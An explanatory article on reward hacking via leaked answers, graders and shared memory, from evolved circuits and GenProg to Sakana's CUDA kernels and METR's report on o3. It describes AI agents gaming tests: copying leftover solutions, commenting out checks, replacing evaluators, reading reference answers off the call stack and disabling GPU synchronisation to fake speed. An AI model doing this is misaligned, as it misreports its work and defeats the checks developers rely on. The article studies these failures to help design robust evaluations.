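# Reward hacking through unintended access to data or memory, and restricting that access as a remedy

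## How a rewarded agent comes to use information it was not meant to have

Reward hacking, which researchers also call specification gaming, means earning high reward in a way the designer of a task did not intend. It occurs in machine-learning systems that improve by trial and error. In many cases, the system can reach a copy of the answer, or of the tests that will judge the answer, and learns to use that copy instead of doing the work. Such cases range from early experiments with evolved programs to the coding agents of 2025 and 2026. The obvious remedy is to remove the copy, but how well that works depends on how these systems learn the habit.

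Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by scoring what it does. The agent takes actions, each of which changes its situation, and at some point it receives a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that picks its actions, usually by giving each possible action a probability in each situation. Training shifts the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more probable. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer had in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the scoring process actually delivers. Training uses only the observed reward.

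In most recent cases the agent is a large language model connected to tools. It reads files, runs commands in a sandbox (an isolated computer environment), looks at the results and continues until it submits its work. One complete attempt is called a rollout. The environment is everything the task supplies: instructions, files, tools, network access and the grader. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines a grader as logic that scores some aspect of the agent's performance. The grader may be an ordinary program or another model.

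For coding agents, the grader usually runs tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the standard setup. The builder of the environment takes a real software project and restores it to an earlier state, the base commit, in which a bug was still present. The agent gets this version of the project and a description of the bug, but not the hidden tests, which fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. If they pass on the agent's version, the agent earns the reward. The original programmers' fix is stored as the reference answer. These rewards need no human judge, so developers can compute them in very large numbers.

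Suppose an agent's task is to write a function that counts the working days between two dates. Its folder holds the instructions, a half-finished program and a file called solution.py, which contains a correct function that the person who built the task forgot to delete. Hidden tests call the agent's function on forty pairs of dates, and the reward is 1 if every count is right and 0 otherwise. The agent can write the function itself, which means handling leap years and public holidays and avoiding off-by-one errors, or it can find solution.py and copy it. A correct function earns the same reward whether the agent wrote it or copied it.

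*Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training agents on a mixture of tasks, describes a model that found a leftover implementation in a build folder and copied it into the directory where its own code belonged. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), a guide for people who write command-line tasks, warns that an agent can generally read anything the set-up script puts into its environment, and that it may copy the reference answer if it can reach it. Tests belong in a separate folder, which the benchmark's software copies into the environment only when the tests are about to run.

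A leak channel is any route by which a reference answer, a hidden test or other off-task information can reach the agent. Access restriction means removing or blocking that route, for example by deleting solution.py. Telling the agent not to open the file, or penalizing it for doing so, does not count as access restriction.

### Reading, altering and remembering

Copying from solution.py leaves the scoring as the designer built it. The grader runs the right tests on the submitted function and reports the right result. But if the test file is also in the folder and the agent has permission to write to it, the agent can delete the tests that fail. Everitt and colleagues call this reward tampering, which they define as inappropriate influence by the agent on the process that produces its reward. The agent can change the reward function itself, such as the grader's source code, or the information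 the reward function uses. They distinguish tampering from the broader notion of reward hacking, which covers unintended reward obtained for any reason. Tampering depends on what the agent does to a file rather than which file it is, so an agent that only reads solution.py is using stored information, but it would be tampering with the grading if it overwrote a stored answer to match its own wrong output.

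*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, makes a similar distinction. It uses "solution contamination" for cases where a model accesses information that improperly reveals the solution, and "grader gaming" for cases where a model exploits a gap in the automated scoring. Grader gaming is broader than tampering because it includes solutions that merely special-case the tests. In CAISI's logs for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes, at least 0.1% of runs succeeded through contamination, by looking up newer versions of the code, and at least 0.2% through gaming, by commenting out the checks. On an internal security benchmark, the gaming figure was at least 4.8%, with models crashing the target server instead of exploiting the particular flaw the task specified.

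None of this depends on whether the model understood that the information was off limits. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, states that the evaluator's intent matters to the validity of a measurement, and that a model may undermine a test without breaking any rule written in its instructions. In training, too, an agent that believes solution.py is a legitimate hint receives the same reward for copying it as an agent that has clear evidence the file was leaked.

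The answer may also lie in the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Developers train language models on text that includes public code and public test questions, so a model may reproduce a fix it has seen. Gui counts such recall as honest work because the knowledge is already in the model when the run begins. That rule is reasonable for judging an agent's conduct, but less suitable for testing whether the agent can solve new problems, because a remembered answer inflates a score just as a copied one does, and deleting files cannot remove it. An agent can also recall a fix and then try to retrieve it within a single run. In one of Gui's traces, a model recalled that the public version of a video library contained the relevant fix, then issued a command to download it, which failed because the sandbox had no network.

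### What makes a stored answer worth reading

An agent rewarded for right answers seems to have an obvious use for the answer sheet. A formal account of that incentive shows exactly what restricting access changes and what it leaves in place. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives such an account using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with three kinds of node: decisions, which the agent makes; utilities, which it maximises; and everything else. An arrow into a decision marks something the agent can observe before it decides.

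A diagram of the working-days task needs only four nodes. T is the task (the instructions and starting files), A is the reference answer, D is the agent's decision (here, the output it submits), and R is the reward. An arrow runs from T to A because someone wrote the answer for that task, and another runs from T to D because the agent reads the instructions. Arrows run from D and A to R because the reward depends on how the submitted function's behavior compares with the reference answer's. The leak adds an arrow from A to D.

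Write V* for the highest expected reward that any policy can reach in a given diagram. An observation is material if V* falls when one deletes its arrow into the decision. A variable has value of information if it would be material once the agent could see it. To find out from the graph alone, add the arrow from the variable X to the decision and ask whether X still tells one anything about the reward when one already knows the decision and all the agent's other observations. If it does not, the observation is "nonrequisite", and in symbols

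X ⊥ U | (Pa(D) ∪ {D}) \ {X},

where U stands for the utilities that the decision can affect, Pa(D) for everything the agent observes, and ⊥ for independence that one can read off the arrows. Everitt and colleagues prove that this test is as sharp as a test on the graph can be. Whenever X passes as requisite, some choice of numbers for the graph gives it positive value; whenever it fails, no choice does.

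Someone who has the instructions (T) and the submitted function (D) may still not know whether the function will pass. Seeing the reference answer (A) would help, because A has its own arrow to the reward (R) that neither T nor D blocks. So A is requisite, and the graph admits value of information for it. A second copy of the instructions would not be requisite, because everything it could reveal about the reward is already in T.

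A policy in this framework is any function from observations to decisions, however hard that function is to compute. If the instructions fully determine the correct behaviour, an agent with unlimited reasoning ability could derive the answer from T and would gain nothing by reading A, even though the structure of the graph allows A to have value. For a real agent, A has value partly because the tests check details that the instructions leave open, such as whether a public holiday that falls on a Sunday moves to the Monday, and partly because the agent cannot do some of the work reliably. The diagram can represent this unreliable work by treating the answer as random given the task, which is roughly how it looks to a system that cannot work it out.

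Suppose honest attempts pass the tests one time in five, while attempts that copy pass nine times in ten. Copied code can still break, as in another case from *Maco-RL* where the agent had to repair import errors after recovering code from a parallel source directory. With the arrow from A to D, the best available policy is to copy, and V* is 0.9. Without the arrow, V* is 0.2, so access to the reference answer adds 0.7 to V* for this agent.

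Restricting access deletes the arrow from A to D. Everitt and colleagues analyze this kind of remedy for a university that predicts applicants' grades. Their predictor sees which high school an applicant attended, and because race influences the school, every optimal prediction responds to race. Removing the predictor's access to the school also removes the incentive to respond to race. But race now has value of information, which it lacked while the predictor could see the school. If the predictor gained access to an applicant's race, perhaps through an unforeseen correlation, it would use it. Similarly, deleting the file that holds the reference answer removes the opportunity to read it there but leaves the answer's value at 0.7. The agent can still gain that value through any other path from A to D, such as a compiled copy in a cache or a later version of the project on the web. Moving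 to another leak channel after the designer has closed one is called displacement, and the diagram gives a reason to expect it wherever a second channel exists.

Altering the grader requires a different arrow in the diagram from reading a leaked answer. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can have an incentive to control a variable X, as a means to reward, only if a directed path leads from the decision through X to the utility. The leak diagram has no arrow from D to A, so the agent has no such incentive to change the reference answer and gains only by seeing it. If the agent can write to the grader, there is also a path from D through the grader to R. Locking a file removes an arrow out of the decision, whereas hiding a file removes an arrow into it. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measures both evaluator tampering and access to held-out data in agents doing machine-learning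 work. The agents tried to tamper with the evaluator in about half of all episodes. Locking the evaluator eliminated those attempts and added a median of 25 to 31% to running time. Such a lock does not by itself hide the held-out data, so the benchmark tracks access to that data separately.

The main limit of the diagrams, as Everitt and colleagues point out, is that they do not show the relative strength of incentives. They also describe optimal policies, and no agent starts training with one, so they do not explain how an agent that has never opened solution.py learns to copy from it.

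### How training amplifies a rare leak

Suppose a share x of the agent's rollouts open solution.py and copy the answer, while the remaining 1 − x do the work honestly. If copying earns an average reward of L and honest work earns an average of H, the average reward over all rollouts is xL + (1 − x)H. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) analyses mixtures like this one, in which the strategies stay fixed and training changes only their shares.

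How fast the shares change depends on the learning rule. A policy gradient method nudges the model's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. The natural policy gradient does the same but measures the size of a step by how far the probabilities move, and under it the mathematics comes out very clean. Each strategy's share changes at a rate equal to the share times the amount by which the strategy's reward exceeds the average. For copying, that excess is L − xL − (1 − x)H, or (1 − x)(L − H), and so

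dx/dt = x(1 − x)(L − H).

In evolutionary game theory, this is the replicator equation, which describes how a fitter type spreads through a population. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) had already connected it to policy gradients. The factor x(1 − x) is tiny when copying is very rare or nearly universal and largest when the two kinds are equally common.

The equation is even simpler when written for the log-odds of copying, ln(x / (1 − x)), instead of the share x, because the log-odds change at a constant rate, L − H. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the step-by-step version, in which each update multiplies every action's probability by the exponential of its value and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The odds between two strategies with a fixed gap in value therefore change by the same factor at every step.

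If H = 0.2, L = 0.9, and 1% of rollouts copy at the start, the log-odds of copying begin at ln(1/99), about −4.6, and rise by 0.7 per unit of training. A unit is an arbitrary amount of training that depends on the learning rate. The log-odds reach zero, where half of all attempts copy, after about 6.6 units (4.6 / 0.7). The odds of copying roughly double with each unit, because e^0.7 is about 2.

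| Units of training | Share of attempts that copy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.21 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.23 |
| 4 | 14% | 0.30 |
| 6.6 | 50% | 0.55 |
| 8 | 73% | 0.71 |
| 10 | 92% | 0.84 |
| 13 | 99% | 0.89 |

The agent's honest attempts succeed one time in five throughout, and by the end it makes hardly any, but the last column alone would suggest that it is learning to program. The point at which such an agent counts as a reward hacker is a matter of convention. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) mainly uses the point at which responses that exploit the loophole outnumber correct ones. If only honest successes count as correct, the agent in the table reaches that point when it copies in one attempt out of six, after about 4.3 units.

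One part of this account, that reinforcement learning selects among strategies a model already has, has decent support from a deliberately artificial experiment on language models. Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answered correctly when the question was labelled A and refused when it was labelled B; "Bob" did the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model picked each name about half the time. The experimenters then ran reinforcement learning on A-labelled questions only, rewarding correct answers but not the choice of name. The model came to choose Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A-labelled questions and fell from 40% to zero on B-labelled ones. Because the questions behind the two labels were identical, the model had not lost the ability to answer them. Training had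 changed which of its two existing strategies it used. A 27-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern. The experimenters do not claim that natural failures look much like this, and their two strategies started out about equally likely, not at 99 to 1.

The simple equation overstates how quickly copying spreads from a small starting share. Barzdukas and colleagues show that under the ordinary gradient, a strategy's own share multiplies the push it receives, so a rare strategy grows slowly. With the same numbers and step size, copying then needs about 77 units to reach half of all attempts, instead of 6.6. Strategies with less than the best reward still fade to nothing, so the end state is the same. Real training runs follow neither equation exactly. *SimHack* (2026), a study of how to predict the onset of hacking before training begins, found that a model with a higher initial rate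 of hacking can take substantially longer to reach the point where hacking dominates, and that the same model can reach it at very different times under different training recipes. Two fixed strategies with two fixed rewards cannot reproduce these results. In a real run, honest work also improves, and the order of the tasks keeps changing the gap between the rewards. The figure of 6.6 therefore illustrates compounding but should not be used as a forecast.

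Despite these complications, the equation still shows that if x is zero, it stays zero, because training cannot reward a copy that no rollout makes. In practice, a strategy can also be too rare to appear during training. Each training step in the Alice and Bob runs used 256 attempts, so a strategy with a 1% share would appear two or three times per step, while one with a share of one in a million would appear about once in 3,900 steps. Those runs lasted 500 steps. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gives a real example from a small testbed for reward hacking, although the loophole there is a flawed proxy for the true reward and not specifically a stored answer. Of eight off-the-shelf models, only two learned to exploit it during reinforcement learning. The experimenters then fine-tuned the models that had not learned it on some 15,600 examples, of which 1.2%, fewer than 200, demonstrated the hack. These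 models still began reinforcement learning with a hacking rate near zero, but they learned the exploit within 100 steps, and in two of them the rate peaked at between 80 and 90%.

*The Invisible Leash* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers and found that training mostly made it easier to obtain answers the original model could already reach with enough attempts. On one type of puzzle, the trained model succeeded on the first attempt 28% of the time and the original 4%, but given 1,024 attempts, the original solved 40% of the questions and the trained model only 30%. Training did produce new solutions on some tasks, so a low starting rate of copying does not guarantee that an agent won't learn to copy. An agent can also bring the habit from earlier training. Gui found models searching for leaked answers in an environment that had none, and he interprets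 this as a shortcut they had learned in environments that did leak answers. He inferred this from the behaviour of finished models and could not inspect their training, but it fits the arithmetic, since a habit learned elsewhere would make x nonzero.

The difference L − H matters as much as how common copying is at the start. If honest work passes 85% of the time and copying 90%, the log-odds of copying rise by 0.05 per unit, and copying takes 92 units to go from 1% to one half. If both pass equally often, nothing drives copying upward, and the ordinary gradient may even favour honesty. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that when several strategies tie for the highest reward and a worse one is also in play, whichever of the tied strategies started out more common pulls further ahead of the others. Training therefore gives an agent that already does the job well, and mostly honestly, little push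 towards copying from an open answer file.

The pressure is therefore greatest on hard tasks, where H is close to zero and nearly all the available reward comes through the leak. Gui's models did make most of their attempts on the hardest problems. The way developers choose training tasks can make this worse. An agent learns little from a task it always solves or always fails, so developers look for tasks with mixed results. Gui, for example, selected tasks by how much the reward varied between repeated rollouts. Such a rule should exclude a task far beyond the agent's ability, because every honest attempt scores zero. But if solution.py is left in the folder and the agent finds it in one rollout in ten, the scores become mixed and the filter keeps the task.

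## Early cases in evolved programs, circuits and game-playing agents

A strategy that scores well through leaked information can spread without reinforcement learning. An evolutionary algorithm generates a population of candidate designs, scores each with a fitness function, and builds the next generation from altered copies of the high scorers, including any that exploit a leak. Researchers encountered such exploits well before language-model agents, but they usually fixed the fault and left it out of the published paper. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of surprising results, some of them exploits of this kind. The organisers chose the most striking of 90 submissions, so the collection is good evidence that such exploits happen but can't be used to estimate how often.

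### Clues in the surroundings

Paul Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output voltage swings at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. His algorithm connected ten transistors through a board of programmable switches and measured what each physical circuit did. Bird and Layzell explain in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002) that transistors wired at random almost never oscillate, so a score for oscillation alone could not guide the search. Layzell therefore rewarded any strong output, even noise, and added a bonus for a steady frequency near the target.

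Ten of Layzell's 20 runs produced working oscillators. But an oscilloscope showed that some other high-scoring circuits were producing only a weak signal with a rapidly fluctuating frequency. They seem to have been amplifying radio waves from nearby PCs, which were stable during each two-millisecond measurement. The printed tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. The radio signal worked like a stored answer, though nobody had put it there as one, because the circuit could pass on an oscillation that another machine had made. Layzell had given the frequency bonus only above 60 Hz so that circuits could not earn it from the 50 Hz hum of the British mains, but the PCs' signals were above that limit. Bird and Layzell report no fix. They were interested in how new sensors evolve, and the radio was a success for that purpose.

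Information can also leak through the order of events. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, studied how neural networks can learn a new task without forgetting an old one. According to Lehman and colleagues, simulated animals met a series of objects and had to learn from reward and punishment which ones were safe to eat. The researchers reshuffled which objects were poisonous in every generation, so that evolution could not build the answer into the networks. Yet some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensor input. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could keep eating correctly by doing the opposite of whatever its last reward suggested. The researchers discovered the trick because the networks were suspiciously simple, and they stopped it by randomising the order of the objects.

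Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms (small self-copying programs) cope with high mutation rates, and he wanted to stop them from evolving faster replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that he had been using the same inputs in every test, which leaked the fact that a test was under way. Organisms had evolved that did not replicate at all when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly outside it.

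Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones, which slowed the rise in replication rates but did not stop it. Organisms evolved to perform, only some of the time, the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and half of its kind would then gain the extra speed. Ofria finally stopped the rise by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and removing any organism there that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

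### A deleted answer file

GenProg repaired faulty programs by evolving them until they passed a set of tests. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) value it mainly as proof that a machine could produce useful patches for non-trivial bugs. In one set of experiments, the tests compared a program's output with correct output stored in a file. Weimer (2013), one of GenProg's developers, reported in the conference talk *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* that the resulting "fix" was to delete that file, trusted-output.txt, and output nothing.

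Lehman and colleagues add that, several generations into the run, many programs got perfect scores at once. The researchers inspected the programs by hand and found them still plainly broken. One program had deleted all the target files when it ran. The test function gave full marks if the files were missing, so the other programs scored perfectly too. After that, a program's score no longer depended on what it did, so selection could not favor better programs.

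This is tampering, since the program never used the contents of the file. It also shows the limits of a sandbox. The paper that Lehman and colleagues cite for the episode, *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* (Schulte, Forrest and Weimer, 2010), does not mention it, but does explain that the researchers ran the tests inside a virtual machine because randomly altered machine instructions could do anything. A virtual machine protects the host computer, but not an answer file stored inside it with the program. Weimer suggested that anyone writing tests quickly check whether an empty program, an endless loop or a program that always crashes would pass. Trying an empty program would have exposed the weak tests behind another of GenProg's repairs. The tests for a sorting program checked only that the output was in order, so GenProg made the program return an empty list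 every time.

### Replaying a memorised game

The Arcade Learning Environment is a collection of Atari 2600 games that researchers use to test game-playing agents. In its original form, every game began in the same state, and the same sequence of joystick actions always led to the same result. An agent could therefore earn a high score by replaying a list of actions without looking at the screen.

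Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested the Brute, an algorithm that some of them had built to exploit games in which the same actions always earn the same score. The Brute keeps a tree of every action sequence it has tried, follows the best one found so far, and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better one. It needs to try each sequence only once because the score will not change. In an earlier evaluation, under different rules, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of its day on 45 of 55 games.

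The Brute was designed to memorise, so its results do not show how much ordinary agents did. Hausknecht and Stone, whose results Machado and colleagues reprint, provide some evidence on this by comparing two versions of an evolved game-player. The version that had memorised its games did significantly worse once the games contained a little randomness. The version trained with some randomness scored lower in the original games but was less affected when conditions changed.

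Machado and colleagues proposed a remedy called sticky actions. At every time step, the environment repeats the agent's previous action instead of taking its new one with probability ς, which they set to 0.25. The probability that a new action takes effect after exactly k repeats is ς^k(1 − ς), although the paper swaps ς and 1 − ς in this formula. Three quarters of changes take effect at once, and the average delay is a third of a step. An agent that watches the screen can usually correct for such a short delay, but an agent replaying a list of actions cannot, so its delays add up. A list with 20 changes of action runs exactly on time with probability 0.75^20, or about one time in 300.

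Machado and colleagues ran the Brute and two learning methods, DQN and Sarsa(λ), with and without sticky actions. DQN is a neural network that learns from the screen image, and Sarsa(λ) is an older method that they supplied with hand-designed features.

| Game | The Brute | DQN | Sarsa(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 3,501 → 3,123 | 4,173 → 3,411 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 4,687 → 4,552 | 2,098 → 1,851 |
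| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.2 → 31.6 | 32.1 → 31.8 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,397 → 1,431 | 1,340 → 1,204 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 673 → 687 | 723 → 583 |

*Average scores without and then with sticky actions, after 50 million frames of play.*

The Brute scored highest in Asterix and Space Invaders without randomness, but came last in every game once randomness was added. DQN's score fell by about 11% in Asterix and changed by no more than 3% in the other games, while Sarsa(λ)'s fell by between 10 and 19% in four of the five, so the remedy also somewhat lowered the scores of methods that were not designed to memorise. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for this kind of research, also reports that sticky actions typically lower the scores of DQN and its successor Rainbow, though Rainbow stays ahead. The framework still turns them on by default, and *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning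 Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) used the 0.25 setting in all its experiments.

### A photograph hidden in a map

CycleGAN is an image-translation system made of two neural networks that learn together. In the version that Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained, one network, F, turned aerial photographs into street maps, and the other, G, turned maps into photographs. Training had two aims. Each output had to look like a genuine map or photograph, and a round trip had to return the original image, which meant making

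‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

as small as possible for photographs x and maps y. There is no reward here and no agent in the usual sense, but the quantity that training minimises plays the same part as a reward.

The round trip was meant to make the map represent the photograph's content through its roads and buildings. But a street map does not record the colour of a roof or the position of every tree, so many different photographs fit the same map. The photograph therefore cannot be reconstructed exactly from roads and buildings alone, and training rewarded any other way of encoding the missing details.

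Chu and colleagues noticed that the reconstructions were too good. One photograph showed a pattern of black dots on a white roof, and the dots reappeared in the reconstruction even though the map showed that area as solid grey. When the researchers boosted the contrast of the map, they found fine variation in areas that looked blank. Adding fine-grained noise of only about 3 brightness levels out of 256 to the map damaged the reconstruction nearly as much as any amount of noise could, while smoother noise did little harm. Saving the map as an ordinary JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. F had been encoding most of the information about the photograph in the map as a faint, fine-grained signal, which G used to reconstruct the photograph.

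Unlike in the other cases, the trained system created the data store itself. Deleting a file could not fix the problem, because F needs the photograph as its input and has to produce a map. Chu and colleagues suggested giving the map an extra image channel to carry the additional details openly, but left testing this to later work. Noise easily destroyed the hidden signal, but they applied it only to networks that had finished training. Networks trained with noise from the start might have learned a more robust code.

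### Removing the information or making it useless

Randomization can make a leaked answer useless, which deleting it does not do. After the researchers shuffled the food and poison, a network could still sense its last reward, but that reward no longer predicted the next object. In the influence diagram, the arrow from the observation to the decision remains, but the observation is now nonrequisite. Displacement is then much less of a concern, because getting the same information by a second route would not help the network either.

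Randomisation works only if it varies whatever the stored information predicts. Ellefsen and colleagues had already randomised which objects were poisonous, but the networks used the order in which the objects appeared instead. Some Atari researchers began each game with a random number of idle steps. Machado and colleagues point out that the game is still deterministic after those steps, and that methods like the Brute still do well. In Freeway, the idle steps make no difference.

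Randomizing the tests also fails to stop an agent that has copied a method rather than a list of answers. In the working-days task, an agent that had copied the forty expected outputs would fail on forty new pairs of dates, but one that had copied the function in solution.py would pass, because the function is correct for any dates. The designer has to remove solution.py to prevent this. Randomizing would not have helped against GenProg's deletion either, because a missing file earned full marks whatever it had contained. In that case, the designer has to protect the file or make the test fail without it.

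Experimenters need to know what a circuit is exploiting before they can remove it. Layzell could have switched off the PCs, but other circuits of his had come to depend on the oscilloscope that measured them and stopped working when he unplugged it. Bird and Layzell conclude that this kind of search can exploit any physical property that affects a circuit. They compare such circuits to organisms in unchanging habitats, which can specialise, and say that general solutions appear only where conditions vary. On that reasoning, testing each circuit in several rooms might have worked better than removing the signals from one room, but they did not try it.

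Several of these mechanisms recur in language-model agents. The model in *Maco-RL* copied a leftover implementation from a build folder, much as the radio circuits passed on a finished result, and the scoring could not distinguish the copy from the model's own work. Agents that tampered with their evaluators or commented out the checks did something similar to GenProg's deletion of a file. Programs can still special-case fixed test inputs, and some designers now respond by using fresh inputs, much as Ofria did. A counterpart to CycleGAN's trick is harder to find, since the trick needs one component that writes information and another that learns to read it.

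The closest parallel to the Brute is a model that remembers a published bug fix from its training data. In both cases the information is already inside the agent, so restricting access cannot remove it. Sticky actions worked against the Brute because they changed the game enough that the remembered moves no longer fit. A publicly fixed bug is harder to change in that way, because the remembered fix is working code and will pass new tests as well as old ones.

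## Fast GPU programs that returned the grader's own answer

A graphics processing unit (GPU) carries out thousands of arithmetic operations at once, and large neural networks depend on GPUs. A program that runs on a GPU is called a kernel. Faster kernels save computing time and money, but few engineers write good ones, so several groups have given the job to language models. The task is easy to score automatically because PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks, usually already has a correct but slower version of each operation. The model's kernel has to produce the same output in less time.

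Suppose the operation is a running total, which turns the input 3, 1, 4, 1 into 3, 4, 8, 9. A typical grader generates a random input, runs PyTorch's version to get the reference answer, runs the agent's kernel on the same input, and checks that the two outputs match within a small tolerance. It then times the kernel over many more runs. The speed-up is PyTorch's time divided by the kernel's time.

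The grader computes this reference answer during grading, whereas solution.py was left accessible by mistake. It usually does so in the same process (a running program with its own area of memory) that then calls the kernel. Using one process is the simplest arrangement, and it also makes short operations easier to time. According to the Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, one operation in the original KernelBench, a set of 250 kernel-writing tasks, took only 0.013 milliseconds. Sending the data to another process and back could easily take longer than that.

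The agent's code therefore shares memory with the answer and may return it by accident. When PyTorch has finished with a block of GPU memory, it keeps the block for reuse, because requesting new memory is slow, and does not erase the contents. Suppose the grader has run PyTorch's version once to time it and has discarded the result, 3, 4, 8, 9. Those numbers are still in the block. The agent's kernel then requests space for four numbers and gets the same block, but because of a bug it never writes anything there. It still outputs the correct answer, 3, 4, 8, 9, in almost no time.

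### Sakana AI's record speed-ups

On 20 February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented a system that writes kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported in *The AI CUDA Engineer* that the system had matched or beaten PyTorch on 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those tasks and 1.34 times on all 250. A few operations ran at least 50 times faster, and Sakana advertised gains of 10 to 100 times. The company also released more than 17,000 kernels that it described as verified.

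The system ran an evolutionary search in which language models supplied the variations, and it did not train any model. It asked a group of language models for four new kernels at a time, compared each kernel's output with PyTorch's, and measured its speed. It then showed the models up to five earlier kernels that had passed, ordered from slowest to fastest, and asked for a better one. A kernel that returned leftover memory would pass the check, run faster than any kernel that did the computation, and go to the end of the list as the best example so far.

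Sakana had published the kernels, so other people could run them, but they could not reproduce the speed-ups. In a statement posted on 22 February and reproduced on the wiki page *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana credited readers, including one posting as main_horse, with finding that the system had cheated. Sakana said the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The company did not explain the exploit further in the statement, but reused memory of the kind described above would have had this effect. Sakana apologised, said it had strengthened the evaluation, and promised a revised paper. Its chief executive, David Ha, said preliminary results put the real gains closer to 10% to 100%, according to Techmeme's summary of a Nikkei Asia report.

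In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues published the revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran an updated version of their system on KernelBench's 200 simpler tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times. When they excluded tasks with flaws that a kernel could exploit, the average fell to 1.49 times, which is within Ha's range. Their tables list nearly 90 of the 200 tasks as flawed, in most cases because a language model judged PyTorch's version needlessly slow.

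In one of their examples of such flaws, the task is to multiply a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except along its diagonal. The PyTorch baseline did a full matrix multiplication, although scaling each row by a single number gives the same result. A kernel that scaled the rows ran 51 times faster. The original paper had named diagonal matrix multiplication as one of its successes, with a speed-up of at least 50 times. The kernel's output is correct, but most of the gain comes from the inefficient baseline.

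The other task ends with a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. The list here has only one entry, so its share is always 1 and the final output is the same whatever the input. The kernel used this constant and ran about 124 times faster than PyTorch. Its code still contains the loops for the earlier steps but never uses their result.

Neither of these kernels read a stored answer. The fall from 3.13 to 1.49 therefore measures the effect of badly designed tasks, not how many of the February kernels relied on the memory exploit.

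Lange and colleagues also built a benchmark, robust-kbench, in which a kernel must pass with several input sizes, weight initializations and random seeds. On 11 of its 12 tasks, the best kernels ran at 0.91 to 3.93 times the speed of PyTorch on the same type of GPU. The twelfth task used a different baseline. Sakana AI's web page now shows only the revised paper's title and abstract.

### A kernel that searched for the reference

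The language models in Sakana's system may have found the leftover answer by accident. In June 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do on their own, reported a search that was clearly deliberate. Its report, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, deals mainly with o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. In one task, o3 had to write a fast kernel, and the grader compared the kernel's output with a known correct answer.

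METR's grader calculated the reference answer before it called o3's kernel. When one Python function calls another, Python keeps the first function's variables until the second finishes, and running code can inspect this chain of waiting functions, called the call stack. The kernel searched the call stack, found the reference answer and returned it. In a code comment, o3 wrote that this route involved "no GPU work".

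The same program also tampered with the timing. A GPU works in the background while the main program carries on, so a grader has to wait for the GPU to finish before it stops the clock. o3's code disabled synchronise, the PyTorch command that makes the grader wait. If the code could not find the reference answer, it ran a real GPU computation, then disabled synchronise again. Hiding the answer would therefore have forced it to do the work, but would not have kept the timing accurate.

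o3 also found a way to pass without any answer. In another run, it returned an object that redefined what "equal" meant, so that a comparison with any other output came out as true.

METR found reward hacking in 39 of 128 runs (30.4%) on RE-Bench, its set of AI research tasks. All 39 came from three tasks: 21 of 21 runs on speeding up a fine-tuning script, 12 of 28 on building a program to solve coding-contest problems in Rust, and 6 of 24 on the kernel. The 30.4% includes exploits other than copying answers. In the Rust task, for instance, o3 sometimes replaced the evaluator with one that always gave full marks. It also often wrote code to read answers that the task did not contain, and METR counted those attempts because they looked like a habit from training.

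On HCAST, a larger set of METR's tasks, the rate was only 8 in 1,087 runs, or 0.7%. One possible reason is that agents could read the whole scoring function in the RE-Bench tasks, which showed them how the grader worked and may have given them the idea of exploiting it. METR notes that RE-Bench may also be harder, and that METR used different supporting software for the two sets.

The true rates could be higher. On RE-Bench, METR inspected unusually high scores, then read every run on the three tasks where this had turned up hacking. On HCAST, it relied on another model to flag suspicious runs. When METR tried both methods on runs by an older model, it found five cases in total, but only two were caught by both methods. METR's figures also come from an earlier version of o3, although it saw similar results with the released version.

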